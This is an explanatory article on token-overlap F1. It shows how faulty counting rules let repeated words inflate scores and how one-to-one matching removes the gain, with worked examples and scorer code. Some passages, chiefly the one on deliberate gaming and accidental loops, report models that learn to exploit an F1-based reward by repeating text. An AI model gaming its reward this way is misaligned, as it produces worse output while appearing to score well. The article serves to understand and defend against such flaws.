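# Repeated words and token-overlap F1: how repetition inflates scores for generated text, and how one-to-one matching prevents it

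## What does token-overlap F1 measure in a generated text?

Token-overlap F1 measures how closely the words in a machine-generated text match those in a reference text, usually written by a person. The score runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they consist of the same words. Researchers who build question-answering systems have reported it for a decade because it needs no human judge and takes little computation. However, a text can score higher just by repeating a shared word if the program counts every copy as a match, even when the reference contains the word only once.

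Token-overlap F1 compares the generated text, called the *candidate*, with a *reference*. In question answering, the reference is an answer that an annotator wrote or marked in a passage. In translation, it is a human translation of the same sentence.

### From text to tokens

The program first splits both texts into *tokens*, the units it will compare, which in English are usually words. It also applies *normalisation*, which removes differences that shouldn't affect the score. Most current work follows *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles and ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" when scoring. The official scoring script for a later version of the collection also lower-cases the text and removes extra spaces, according to the documentation of AllenNLP's *squad* module, which copies the script's functions. After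 these steps, "The Mat." and "mat" are identical.

This is mostly harmless for short English answers, but it needs adjusting elsewhere. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on faster inference for language models, replaces commas between digits with spaces so that "2,4,1,3" and "2, 4, 1, 3" match; deleting the commas would have turned the first into the single token "2413". Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of how language models fail to recall facts, splits them into characters, which means their F1 can't be compared with that of other languages. In *IndoNutriQA*, a set of clinical-nutrition questions in Indonesian by Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026), the step that removes English articles also deletes the "A" from "vitamin A", and 67 of the 911 reference answers contain a standalone "a". They report that F1 hardly changes, because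 the same deletion happens in both the generated and reference answers. But exact match, the stricter score that gives 1 for identical normalised texts and 0 for anything else, then counts "vitamin" and "vitamin A" as identical.

Token-overlap F1 ignores word order. *SQuAD* treats both texts as "bags of tokens", so when the reference is "the cat is on the mat", "the mat is on the cat" gets the same score as an exact copy.

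### Precision, recall and the formula

Three numbers go into the score. Call the number of matching tokens *M* (the overlap count), the length of the candidate *m* and the length of the reference *k*. *Precision* is M/m, the share of the candidate that matches something in the reference. *Recall* is M/k, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Putting in M/m and M/k gives 2M²/(mk) on top and M(m + k)/(mk) below, and nearly everything cancels:

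**F1 = 2M / (m + k)**

F1 equals twice the overlap divided by the combined length of the two texts. *PiCA* (2026), a paper on training models that use search engines, writes the score in this form, which is easier to reason about. Each extra token adds 1 to the denominator, and if it matches, it also adds 2 to the numerator.

The reference "the cat is on the mat" and the candidate "a dog sat on the mat" each have six tokens, counting articles. They share "on", "the" and "mat", so M = 3, precision and recall are both 3/6, and F1 = 6/12 = 0.5, even though the candidate names the wrong animal. Dropping the articles leaves four tokens on each side with two in common, which also happens to give 0.5.

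Precision and recall differ when the candidate and reference have different lengths. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025) uses the score to check whether models that read images still answer in the format a user asks for. In its worked example, the reference is reduced to the single token "positive", and the candidate is "the movie review is positive." Normalisation leaves the candidate with four tokens, one of which matches, so recall is 1, precision is 1/4, and F1 is 2/5, or 0.4. The model gave the right label but lost 0.6 for three extra words. The researchers wanted this penalty because they were testing format, but it would be harsh in most conversations.

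Token-overlap F1 combines precision and recall because a system can inflate either one alone. Turian, Shen and Melamed (2003) make this point in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation*, which argues for scoring translations this way. A candidate that contains only "the" has perfect precision if the word occurs in the reference. A candidate that contains every word in the vocabulary has perfect recall, at least if the reference repeats no word.

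The single word "the" has precision 1 but recall 1/6 against the cat sentence, so its F1 is 2/7, about 0.29. A list of all the words in a 50,000-word vocabulary would have an F1 of 12/50,006, about 0.0002, even with credit for all six reference tokens. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which can never exceed twice the smaller of the two, so a perfect score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other. An ordinary average would give "the" 0.58 and the vocabulary list just over 0.5, and both would outscore the sentence about the dog.

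If the two texts share no tokens, precision and recall are both zero. Calculating their harmonic mean would then mean dividing by zero, so scorers set F1 to 0. If one or both texts are empty after normalisation, Shiono and colleagues follow the SQuAD practice of setting F1 to 1 when both are empty and 0 when only one is. This lets a system earn credit for correctly giving no answer.

A middling F1 score is harder to interpret than to calculate, since even people do not score 1. *SQuAD* scored one human answer per question against the others, and human F1 on the test set was 86.8%, with an exact match of 77.0%. Most of the disagreement was over inessential words. For example, "monsoon trough" has two tokens and "movement of the monsoon trough" has four, not counting "the". They share two, which gives an F1 of 0.67 for what is arguably the same answer.

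Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected over 23,000 human judgments on SQuAD answers that failed exact match. Raters judged 55% of these answers equivalent to the reference. Some of the equivalent answers had an F1 of 0. For example, "Napoleon" scores 0 against the reference "Napoleon's" because the two are different tokens. Bulian and colleagues also object to treating an answer that scores 0.6 as twice as correct as one that scores 0.3. That seems right, since F1 measures shared wording, which is only evidence that an answer is good.

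### Several references

Many datasets supply several references because a question can have more than one good answer. The usual rule is to score the candidate against each reference separately and keep the highest F1. *SQuAD* does this for each question, then averages over all questions. *SpectRAG* (2026), a paper on retrieving documents for multi-step questions, calls the rule standard. If the cat sentence had a second reference, "a dog lay on the mat", the candidate "a dog sat on the mat" would share five tokens with it, and its score would rise from 0.5 to 10/12, or 0.83.

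Under this rule, adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it. F1 scores from a dataset with one reference per question therefore aren't directly comparable to scores from a dataset with five, even if everything else is the same. Bulian and colleagues found that F1 depends heavily on the number of references and comes closer to human judgment as that number grows.

For some datasets, the scorer needs to apply another rule before taking the highest F1 across references. QuAC, a collection of questions people asked in dialogues, includes questions the source passage cannot answer. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), if at least half the references for a question mark it as unanswerable, the model must abstain to get any credit. Otherwise, the scorer drops those references and takes the highest F1 among the rest.

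Turian and colleagues used an earlier alternative to scoring against the best reference. They joined all the references end to end, matched the candidate against the combined text, and capped the number of matches at the average reference length. A candidate could therefore match words from several references at once, whereas scoring against the best reference requires it to resemble one of them.

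### Three uses of the score

Researchers most often use token-overlap F1 to report how well a system performs, and this is still routine in late 2026. *BOS Summary* reports it for QuAC, and *PAIR* reports it for questions about long conversations and for questions that require combining facts from several documents. Researchers also use it for longer texts. Fatyanosa and colleagues' benchmark has reference answers in clinical prose, with a median length of 30 words. The best model on their benchmark reached an F1 of 55.55%, which they report beside scores from other language models acting as judges.

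F1 can also serve as a check on exact match. In *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined an existing method for improving models that answer questions about images. Of the answers that the method changed from wrong to right under exact match, 72.3% had already contained the right words and changed only in form. They therefore also reported token F1 for their own method. On one four-billion-parameter model, average F1 over eight datasets rose from 59.94 to 66.96, which gives some support to their view that the gain was more than a change in phrasing.

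A second use is choosing among a model's outputs, since a translation model can produce hundreds of different translations of one sentence. One method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, samples a batch of translations from the model to serve as references, scores each candidate against them, and selects the candidate with the highest average score. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) describes it as a popular alternative to taking the most probable output.

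Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, tried F1 over single words as a fast first filter in this procedure. The filter kept 20 of 100 sampled translations, and those 20 scored about as well on BEER, a slower and more elaborate metric, as the 20 that BEER would have kept. Filtering with F1 was about 22 times faster.

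The third use is *training*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Token-overlap F1 can serve as the reward. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small model to search Wikipedia and answer questions, with F1 as the reward in some runs and exact match in others. Their training method compares several answers to the same question. If exact match gives all of them 0, the comparison gives no training signal, whereas F1 can still separate them by giving partial credit. Exact match was the worse reward in their runs. But partial credit has drawbacks when a single token determines whether an answer is correct. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports worse results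 on arithmetic and financial questions, where one wrong digit spoils an answer that otherwise overlaps well.

A flaw in F1 matters more when people use the score to choose between texts than when they only report it, and it matters most when they use it to train a model. In reporting, F1 is computed after the text is finished, so a flaw distorts comparisons between systems. A procedure that chooses by F1 will favour texts that benefit from the flaw, but only if the model happens to produce some. Eikema and Aziz concede that bad translations might rank unreasonably high because of flaws in the chosen score, but they think a translation model is unlikely to give such texts much probability. Training changes these probabilities, so if texts that benefit from the flaw earn more reward, the model comes to produce more of them.

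### What counts as a match

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate M. In the cat example, "the" occurs twice in the reference and once in the candidate, and the calculation above counted one match without explaining why.

Published definitions differ in how they count repeated words, so the same two sentences can get different scores. *BOS Summary* mentions only "the number of shared tokens". *PiCA* refers to token *sets*. Taken literally, this means a repeated word appears only once, so the reference has five members instead of six and the example scores 6/11, or 0.55. *SpectRAG* uses multisets, which keep the repeats, and gets 0.5. A program that paired the candidate's single "the" with both occurrences in the reference would count four matches and get 0.67.

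## How can repeating a word raise the score?

Repeating a word raises the score when the program credits each repeat as a new match. A programmer can make this mistake in at least three ways, each of which looks like a sensible way to count shared words. The examples below use the reference "the cat is on the mat", which has six tokens when articles are counted. A scorer that follows SQuAD would delete "the" first, but repeating "mat" or "on" would still raise the score.

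### One-sided counting

The simplest program adds 1 to the overlap count for each token in the candidate that occurs anywhere in the reference. It then uses this total for both precision and recall.

If the candidate is "the" repeated seven times, all seven tokens occur in the six-token reference, so precision is 7/7, recall is 7/6 and F1 is 14/13, or about 1.08. An exact copy of the reference scores 1, which should be the maximum. With n copies of "the", F1 is 2n/(n + 6), which passes 1 at the seventh copy and approaches 2 as n grows.

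The impossible number comes from recall, which can exceed 1 because the program can count seven matches in a reference of six tokens. Precision can't exceed 1, since each candidate token counts at most once.

A score above 1 is clearly wrong, but many inflated scores stay within range. "A dog sat on the mat" gets 0.5 under one-sided counting. If the candidate says "on the mat" three times instead of once, nine of its 12 tokens match and F1 is 18/18, the same score as an exact copy of the reference. Capping scores at 1 would hide the error and give seven copies of "the" a perfect score.

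### Two-sided checking

A more careful program computes precision as the share of the candidate's tokens that occur in the reference, and recall as the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the candidate. Neither share can exceed 1, so F1 can't either, which makes the inflation from repeated words harder to notice.

Seven copies of "the" get precision 1 and recall 2/6, because two of the reference's six words are "the", so F1 is 0.5. A single "the" also gets 0.5. Repetition doesn't raise the score of a candidate with no wrong words, because its precision is already 1 and its recall rises only when it adds a reference word that it lacked.

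Repeating matching words raises the score of a candidate that contains mistakes. In "a dog sat on the mat", three of the six tokens occur in the reference, so precision is 1/2. Four of the six reference tokens occur in the candidate ("on", "mat" and both copies of "the"), so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. If "on the mat" occurs five times after "a dog sat", 15 of the candidate's 18 tokens match, so precision rises to 5/6. Recall is still 2/3, so F1 rises to 0.74.

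The candidate still contains the wrong words "a", "dog" and "sat", but repetition has diluted them from half of its tokens to a sixth. If a candidate has c matching tokens and w wrong ones, its precision is c/(c + w). Each repeat of a matching token adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator, so precision moves towards 1 while the number of errors stays the same.

With n copies of "on the mat", F1 is 4n/(5n + 2). That gives 0.57 for one copy, 0.67 for two, 0.71 for three and 0.77 for ten, and the score never reaches 0.8. Most of the gain comes from the first few copies, so a candidate doesn't have to be very long to benefit.

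For comparison, a candidate that corrects the animal, "a cat sat on the mat", has precision 4/6 and recall 5/6, so its F1 is 20/27, or about 0.74. Under two-sided checking, writing "on the mat" five times raises the score exactly as much as naming the right animal, and a sixth copy raises it further.

The ceiling of 0.8 comes from recall. If recall is R, repeating matched words raises F1 towards a limit of 2R/(1 + R). This limit is 1 for a candidate that contains every word of the reference. "The cat is not on the mat" scores 0.92, and adding five more copies of "on the mat" raises the score to 0.98, although the sentence contradicts the reference.

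### Pair counting

Turian and colleagues draw a grid with the reference along one axis and the candidate along the other, and mark a "hit" in every cell where the two words are identical. They warn against the naive way to measure overlap, which is to count all the hits.

Each of the seven copies of "the" then pairs with both occurrences in the reference, which makes 14 hits. Precision is 14/7, recall is 14/6 and F1 is 28/13, or about 2.15. Pair counting inflates precision because one candidate token can match several reference tokens, and it inflates recall because several candidate tokens can match the same reference token.

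Counting every matching pair gives even a perfect copy the wrong score. The two copies of "the" on each side make four hits and the other four words make one each, so F1 is 16/12, or 1.33, instead of 1. A programmer who tested the scorer by comparing a text with itself would catch this only if the text repeated a word. Many question-answering references are a name or a date, and a test on those would pass. Turian and colleagues propose allowing at most one hit in any row or column of the grid.

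| Candidate | One-sided counting | Two-sided checking | Pair counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" once | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "the" seven times | 1.08 | 0.50 | 2.15 |
| "a dog sat", then "on the mat" once | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| "a dog sat", then "on the mat" five times | 1.25 | 0.74 | 1.67 |
| "the cat is on the mat" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

### Why the harmonic mean does not prevent this

The harmonic mean defeats the one-word candidate and the vocabulary list because each of them gains on one side by losing on the other.

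A credited repeat can't lower F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it lowers neither of them. Under two-sided checking, it raises precision (or leaves it at 1) and doesn't change recall. Under one-sided counting, it raises recall as well.

The formula F1 = 2M/(m + k) shows the same thing for one-sided counting. Each credited repeat adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises any fraction below 2. Without the credit, the repeat would add only to the denominator and the score would fall. The formula doesn't apply to two-sided checking, which has no single overlap count M. In the example with five copies of "on the mat", two-sided checking finds 15 matching words in the candidate and four in the reference.

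The harmonic mean limits how much repetition can raise the score but doesn't eliminate the gain. Under two-sided checking, seven copies of "the" score 0.5, while an ordinary average of 1 and 1/3 would give 0.67.

### Deliberate gaming and accidental loops

Someone who knows how a scorer counts could deliberately pad a text with repeated words. A model can also learn to repeat itself during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded partly for F1-based similarity to human critiques and began to generate the same critique again and again. Language models also repeat themselves for reasons unrelated to scoring, and a faulty scorer counts that repetition the same way.

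Accidental repetition tends to sustain itself. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies models with some of their parameters removed, shows this with the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." When a model was fed several copies in a row, the probability it gave to each next word rose quickly and levelled off near certainty, so a model that starts repeating itself in this way is unlikely to stop.

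Models that are neither small nor damaged also repeat themselves. Weidmann and Roush (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters. Their method lowers the probability of a word only when that word would continue an exact repeat of earlier text. On compressed models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, it cut the rate of loops by about half. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a related failure in models that reason at length before answering. They repeat the same arguments, which filters for identical phrases can miss.

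*RAP* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model is asked about the currency of Panama. The model names the Panamanian Balboa, then the United States Dollar twice, followed by a row of dots. The answer gets 100% for accuracy because both currencies are correct. If the two correct names form one five-token reference, the answer has eight tokens, ignoring the dots, and all of them match. Two-sided checking gives it an F1 of 1, the same as an answer without the repeat, but one-sided counting gives it 1.23, so even an unintended repeat can raise the score.

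Huang and colleagues' measure multiplies accuracy by the cube of the share of the text that isn't repetition, which lowers this answer's score to 24.63%. They use the measure to choose how strongly to discourage a model from reusing words. For one eight-billion-parameter model on a question-answering dataset, tuning with it cut repetition by 93.1% and lowered F1 by only 3.7%. Tuning on F1 alone left nearly all of that repetition in place.

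Whether the repetition is deliberate or accidental matters less once people use the score for selection or training. No one has to intend the exploit, because ordinary repetition loops in generated text provide the first examples of it.

One test for these faults, from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), is to append copies of a good text's last four words and check that the score goes down. The paper applied it to scorers that are language models, and several gave the repetitive version a higher score. All three counting rules also fail the test. When "the cat is on the mat" becomes "the cat is on the mat is on the mat", one-sided counting raises its score from 1 to 1.25, pair counting raises it from 1.33 to 1.63, and two-sided checking leaves it at 1.

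### Written definitions that leave the rule open

A reader often can't tell from a paper how its scorer counts repeats. The phrase "the number of tokens in common" could describe any of these rules. Precision is usually explained as the share of the candidate found in the reference, and recall as the share of the reference found in the candidate. A programmer who follows these explanations literally will implement two-sided checking.

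*Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a smart-home assistant to turn requests into device commands and compares each command with the correct one by token-overlap F1. The paper treats the two commands as sequences, Y and Y*, and defines precision as |Y ∩ Y*| / |Y|. Intersection has a standard meaning for sets, but sequences can contain repeats, so the formula leaves unclear how to count repeated words. If the numerator counts distinct shared words and the denominator counts all tokens, even a perfect copy of the cat sentence has a precision of only 5/6. If the numerator counts every candidate token found in the reference, the formula becomes one-sided counting.

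The same appendix also defines BLEU-1, another word-overlap score, with a formula that credits a word for the smaller of its two counts. The F1 formula probably leaves this rule out as shorthand, and the omission matters little because Guo and colleagues rely mainly on language models as judges. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) also omits the rule for F1, which it bases on "the number of overlapping tokens", but states it for a different score.

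Other papers do state a rule, but the rules differ. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025) converts both texts to sets of unique tokens, and its example scores "cat leaps table quickly" against "the cat leaps over the table" at 0.67. *CDS4RAG* (2026) keeps repeated tokens and adds up the smaller of each word's two counts, which would give 0.6 for the same pair. Neither rule gives extra credit for repeating a word, but a reader told only that the score measures "shared tokens" couldn't confidently reproduce either number. The documentation of micm-nlp, a small software package, is unusually clear that the package compares sets and that repeating a correct word doesn't raise the score.

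Sometimes only the code shows how a metric counts repeated words. Microsoft's *textual similarity evaluators* documentation defines precision and recall by "the number of shared words" without mentioning repeats. The opening comment in *F1Algorithm.cs*, a Microsoft program for the same score, uses the same phrase, but the code intersects the word counts of the two texts, so extra copies of a word don't count as matches.

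Vague definitions probably do little harm as long as researchers reuse code that handles repeats correctly. The risk is greater when someone writes a new scorer from the description. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) tested 17 common packages for computing ROUGE, a family of overlap scores designed for summaries, and found errors in all but one. Scoring code can therefore be wrong for years while hundreds of papers cite it. These results aren't evidence that miscounted repeats are common, because the errors Grusky describes involve things like word stems and confused settings.

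A counting error can also affect training. *PiCA* includes the final answer's F1 score in the reward for its search model. If a reward like this used one-sided counting, training would reward the model for every repeat of a matching word.

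## How does matching each token only once remove the gain?

All three faulty counting rules can count a single token more than once. *One-to-one matching* allows each candidate token and each reference token at most one match. If the reference has two copies of "the" and the candidate has seven, only two of the seven can match, and the other five count as wrong words.

Between 2002 and 2005, machine translation researchers formulated this rule in three ways: limiting a count, choosing cells in a grid, and drawing links between two sentences. When only identical words can match and there is a single reference, all three give the same overlap count, so a programmer can use whichever is easiest to code.

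### Clipping

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU, a precision-based score for machine translation. They noticed that a translation system can get high precision for an absurd sentence by producing too many plausible words, as in their example of seven copies of "the" scored against "the cat is on the mat". They therefore treat a reference word as "exhausted" once a candidate word has matched it.

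The program can match each token only once by comparing counts, without recording which word matched which. For each distinct word in the candidate, it counts the copies in the candidate and in the reference and keeps the smaller number, a step called *clipping*. It then adds up the clipped counts and divides by the length of the candidate to get precision. If the candidate is seven copies of "the" and the reference contains two, the clipped count is 2 and precision is 2/7.

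The length in that division includes the surplus copies, which matters as much as the clipping. If the program left them out of the length as well, precision would be 2/2 and the repeats would not lower it.

BLEU applies the same rule to longer phrases. It counts *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words, and clips each count at the number of times the n-gram occurs in the reference. Seven copies of "the" contain the pair "the the" six times, but the reference never contains it, so precision for pairs is 0. BLEU does not measure recall and instead penalizes short translations.

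### Maximum matching and alignment

Turian and colleagues arrived at the rule by applying an idea from graph theory to their grid of hits. A *matching* is a set of hits in which no two share a row or column, and a *maximum matching* is one with as many hits as possible. A grid can have several maximum matchings, but they all contain the same number of hits, which is the overlap count M.

The 14 hits for seven copies of "the" lie in only two columns, so a matching can include at most two of them. That gives a precision of 2/7 and a recall of 2/6.

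Banerjee and Lavie (2005) use a variation of this procedure in *METEOR*. They object that BLEU compares counts without deciding which word corresponds to which, and they think this can produce false matches, especially for common words such as "the". METEOR therefore builds an *alignment*, in which each word links to at most one word in the other text. If "computer" occurs once in the candidate and twice in the reference, the program first lists both possible links. It then selects the largest set of links in which each word has at most one link, so it keeps only one of the two.

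METEOR also matches related words, in stages. By default, the first stage links identical words, the second links words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and the third links synonyms. Each stage uses only the words that earlier stages left unlinked, so once a reference word has an exact match, a synonym elsewhere in the candidate can't also match it.

When several alignments have the same number of links, METEOR picks the one with the fewest *crossings*. If the two sentences are written one above the other with a line for each link, a crossing is where two lines intersect. In "a dog sat on the mat", the single "the" could link to either "the" in "the cat is on the mat". METEOR links it to the second, because a line to the first would cross the line for "on". This choice doesn't change M, precision or recall, but it affects METEOR's separate penalty for scattered word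 order.

### Why the rules agree

For any word w, let c(w) be the number of copies in the candidate and r(w) the number in the reference. The largest possible one-to-one matching of identical words has this size:

**M = sum over all words w of min(c(w), r(w))**

Each match pairs two copies of the same word, one in the candidate and one in the reference, and no copy can be used twice. If a word w appears c(w) times in the candidate and r(w) times in the reference, it can therefore have at most min(c(w), r(w)) matches. No matching can be larger than the sum of these limits over all words.

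A matching of this size always exists. To build it, we pair the first copy of w in the candidate with the first in the reference, the second with the second, and so on until one text runs out of copies. This gives min(c(w), r(w)) matches. We can do the same for every other word without using any token twice, because no token is a copy of two different words.

With one reference, clipping counts each word as many times as it appears in the text with fewer copies of it. The total equals the size of the two texts' multiset intersection and the number of links in a maximum one-to-one matching of identical words. The exact-word stage of METEOR finds the same number of links.

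The agreement lets a program count words instead of searching for a matching. It depends on different words never matching the same token. Turian and colleagues also describe a version of their score that gives extra credit for runs of words in the right order, and in that version, possible matches can overlap. They conjecture that finding the best matching then becomes NP-hard, which would mean that no fast method is likely to work in every case. Their approximation found a true maximum 99% of the time in simulations on their data.

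The formula also caps F1 at 1. Since min(c(w), r(w)) is never larger than c(w), M can't exceed the sum of all the c(w), which is the candidate's length m. Likewise, M can't exceed the reference's length k. Precision M/m and recall M/k are therefore at most 1, and so is their harmonic mean. F1 equals 1 only when M = m = k, which means the two texts contain the same words the same number of times.

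### What a repeat does to the score

If the candidate already contains a word at least as many times as the reference does, another copy adds a token to the candidate but no match, so F1 changes from 2M/(m + k) to 2M/(m + k + 1). This lowers F1 if M is above zero and leaves it at zero otherwise.

One-to-one matching credits each word up to the number of times it appears in the reference. A repeat that the reference also contains therefore still raises the score, while each copy beyond that number lowers it.

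The table below rescores the running examples against "the cat is on the mat". The last column gives the scores after reducing both texts to sets of distinct words.

| Candidate | Overlap count (one-to-one) | One-to-one F1 | Distinct-word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" once | 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| "the" twice | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "the" seven times | 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| "a dog sat", then "on the mat" once | 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
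| "a dog sat", then "on the mat" twice | 4 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| "a dog sat", then "on the mat" five times | 4 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| "a cat sat on the mat" | 4 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "cat is on the mat" | 5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| "the cat is on the mat" | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seven copies of "the" now score 4/13, or 0.31, where one-sided counting gave 1.08. The first two copies would score 0.50 by themselves. The other five only lower the score, and an eighth would lower it further to 0.29, the same as a single "the".

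Writing "on the mat" a second time raises the score slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. The reference contains "the" twice and the dog sentence used it only once, so the second "the" also counts as a match. The second "on" and the second "mat" have nothing left to match, and they cancel most of that gain. From the third copy on, none of the three words has a match, so the score falls to 0.44 for three copies and 0.33 for five, and continues towards zero as more copies are added.

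A small gain from repetition therefore survives when the reference itself repeats a word. Someone who knew this could add the missing "the" to the end of the dog sentence and raise its score to 8/13, or 0.62, without making the text any better. But this works only once. Under two-sided checking, five copies of "on the mat" raised the score as much as naming the right animal. The sentence with the cat scores 0.67 under one-to-one matching, and no number of copies of "on the mat" gets the dog sentence past 0.53.

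How much a surplus word lowers the score depends on the relative weight of precision and recall. METEOR uses a harmonic mean weighted heavily towards recall, 10PR/(R + 9P). Substituting P = M/m and R = M/k gives 10M/(m + 9k). A surplus token still adds 1 to the denominator, but the denominator is much larger than F1's, so each one lowers the score by a smaller proportion. Before METEOR's word-order penalty, the score is 0.50 when "on the mat" appears once, 0.63 when it appears twice and 0.56 when it appears five times. The score doesn't fall below 0.50 until the phrase appears eight times.

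Banerjee and Lavie had evidence for this weighting. They compared scores with human ratings of seven systems that translated Chinese into English. The correlation was 0.75 for precision alone, 0.94 for recall alone, 0.948 for F1 and 0.952 for the recall-heavy mean. The improvement over F1 is only 0.004 on a sample of seven systems, none of which was trained in a way that rewarded repetition. Plain F1 seems the safer choice for a score that will serve as a training target.

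Scorers can also end up with this weighting by accident. Grusky found that a popular package for ROUGE, a family of metrics for scoring summaries, favours recall because its programmers mixed up two settings of the original program. Although the package implements a ROUGE variant that rewards word order, the weighting still makes surplus words lower the score less than they would under the standard formula.

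### Counting distinct words only

Comparing sets of distinct words, as micm_nlp does, blocks the exploit but does not penalize repetition. In the table, the dog sentence scores 0.55 whether it contains "on the mat" once or five times. If "the cat is on the mat" is followed by a second "is on the mat", as might happen when a model gets stuck in a loop, one-to-one matching lowers the score from 1 to 0.75. Comparing sets leaves it at 1, so training a model on that score would not discourage the repetition.

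Comparing sets of tokens also ignores repeats that belong in the answer, which is the opposite error. "Cat is on the mat" gets a perfect score against "The cat is on the mat". The missing article hardly matters there, but "2 4 1" also scores 1 when the correct answer is the list "2 4 4 1". One-to-one matching gives it 6/7, or about 0.86.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of such repeats in practice. The researchers trained a system to reconstruct a short passage from a single internal state of a language model. One original, leaving out punctuation, was "Rob James may refer to Rob James singer". The reconstruction was "Mark Jones Mark Jones may refer to Mark Jones singer", which gets the name wrong and gives it three times instead of two. Four words match, so F1 is (2 × 4)/(8 + 10), or 0.44, in line with the 0.4 they report.

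Suppose the system had recovered the right name but kept the extra mention. One-to-one matching would give 16/18, or 0.89, because two of the ten words would be left unmatched. Comparing sets would give 1, and one-sided counting would give 1.11. Only the one-to-one score fits a reconstruction that is nearly right but slightly too long.

Two packages for machine-learning frameworks, PaddleNLP and MindNLP, compute ROUGE with Python's set intersection, which keeps one copy of each n-gram. MindNLP's documentation has a worked example that compares word pairs against the reference "the cat was under the bed" and gets 0.8. No pair occurs twice in either sentence, so counting repeats would also give 0.8, and the example doesn't show which rule the code follows. PaddleNLP divides the overlap by the number of n-grams in the reference only. The result is a recall, so extra words don't lower the score,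 whether they are repeated or wrong.

### When there are several references

The methods differ when there is more than one reference. METEOR scores the text against each reference separately and keeps the best score, as is usual for F1. Matching stays one-to-one because each score uses only one reference.

BLEU limits the number of matches for each word to the most copies found in any single reference, so the limits for different words can come from different references. Papineni and colleagues give an example with three references, "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", and the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do". They use it to argue that recall over all the references together would reward a bad translation for including several synonyms. But their precision has the same weakness for single words. Each of the candidate's five words occurs once in some reference,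 so none exceeds its limit and precision is 5/5.

Under one-to-one matching with any single reference, only three of the candidate's five words can be matched. Precision is 3/5 and F1 is 6/8, or 0.75, while "I always do" scores 1. BLEU partly distinguishes the two candidates by matching longer phrases, since only two of the five-word candidate's four word pairs occur in a reference.

Pooling references has an advantage for good translations. In Papineni and colleagues' main example, an 18-word sentence that begins "It is a guide to action" shares phrases with three references, and 17 of its words count as matches. The best single reference would match only 12. The higher figure is arguably fairer, because a competent translator can easily agree with one colleague about the verb and with another about the noun.

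Pooled limits still block repetition, because a second "always" would exceed the limit of one and count as wrong. But scores can exceed 1 if a programmer combines pooled limits with recall against a single reference. Here, dividing the five matches by the three words in the reference would give a recall of 5/3 and an F1 of 1.25.

Turian and colleagues' method of joining the references has the reverse problem. Every match is one-to-one, but the references repeat each other's words, so the combined text contains "I" three times and the candidate "I I I" gets three matches. The method caps matches at the average reference length, which is also three, so precision is 3/3. If recall also uses the average length, F1 is 1. BLEU counts at most one "I", so its precision is 1/3. Each additional reference adds more copies of common words to the combined text for a repetitive candidate to match.

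*metrics.py*, a BLEU implementation in Debian's software archive, stores word counts in a Python `Counter`. It merges the references' counts with `|`, which keeps the larger of two counts for each word, then intersects the result with the candidate's counts using `&`, which keeps the smaller. Replacing `|` with `+` would add the references' counts together and allow three matches for "I".

### Scorers in use

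Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, the standard program for scoring question answering, follows the one-to-one rule. It makes a Counter for each normalised text, intersects the two with `&`, and adds up the remaining counts. It then divides this total by the full length of each text. The script scores each reference answer separately, so the pooling problem doesn't arise.

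PyTerrier, a toolkit for systems that retrieve documents before answering, reuses the same intersection, but if either text is just "yes", "no" or "noanswer", the other must be identical or the score is 0. Without this rule, the candidate "yes yes yes" would get 0.5 against the reference "yes".

Microsoft's scorer for its .NET programming platform also intersects counts, in *F1Algorithm.cs*. It is one of several text scorers that Microsoft (2025) announced as an alternative to evaluation by an AI model. Unusually, its tests check for repetition: *F1EvaluatorTests.cs* uses the BLEU paper's example, which compares seven copies of "the" with "the cat is on the mat". The test requires a score of 0.30769 (4/13), which no other rule discussed so far gives.

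A second, more realistic test in the file compares the sentence about a guide to action with the first of its three references. The candidate uses "the" three times and the reference uses it once. The test requires a score of 0.7059, which corresponds to 12 matches between texts of 18 and 16 words. One-sided counting would also count the two extra copies as matches and give 0.82. Faulty counting can therefore add more than 0.1 to the score of an ordinary, unpadded sentence.

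The same file shows that normalisation can itself create matches. "Completely unrelated sentence." must score 0.1429 against "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.", although the two share no words. That score is 2/14, which is the result if each full stop is a token and the two full stops match. Because matching is one-to-one, adding more full stops to either sentence alone wouldn't raise the score.

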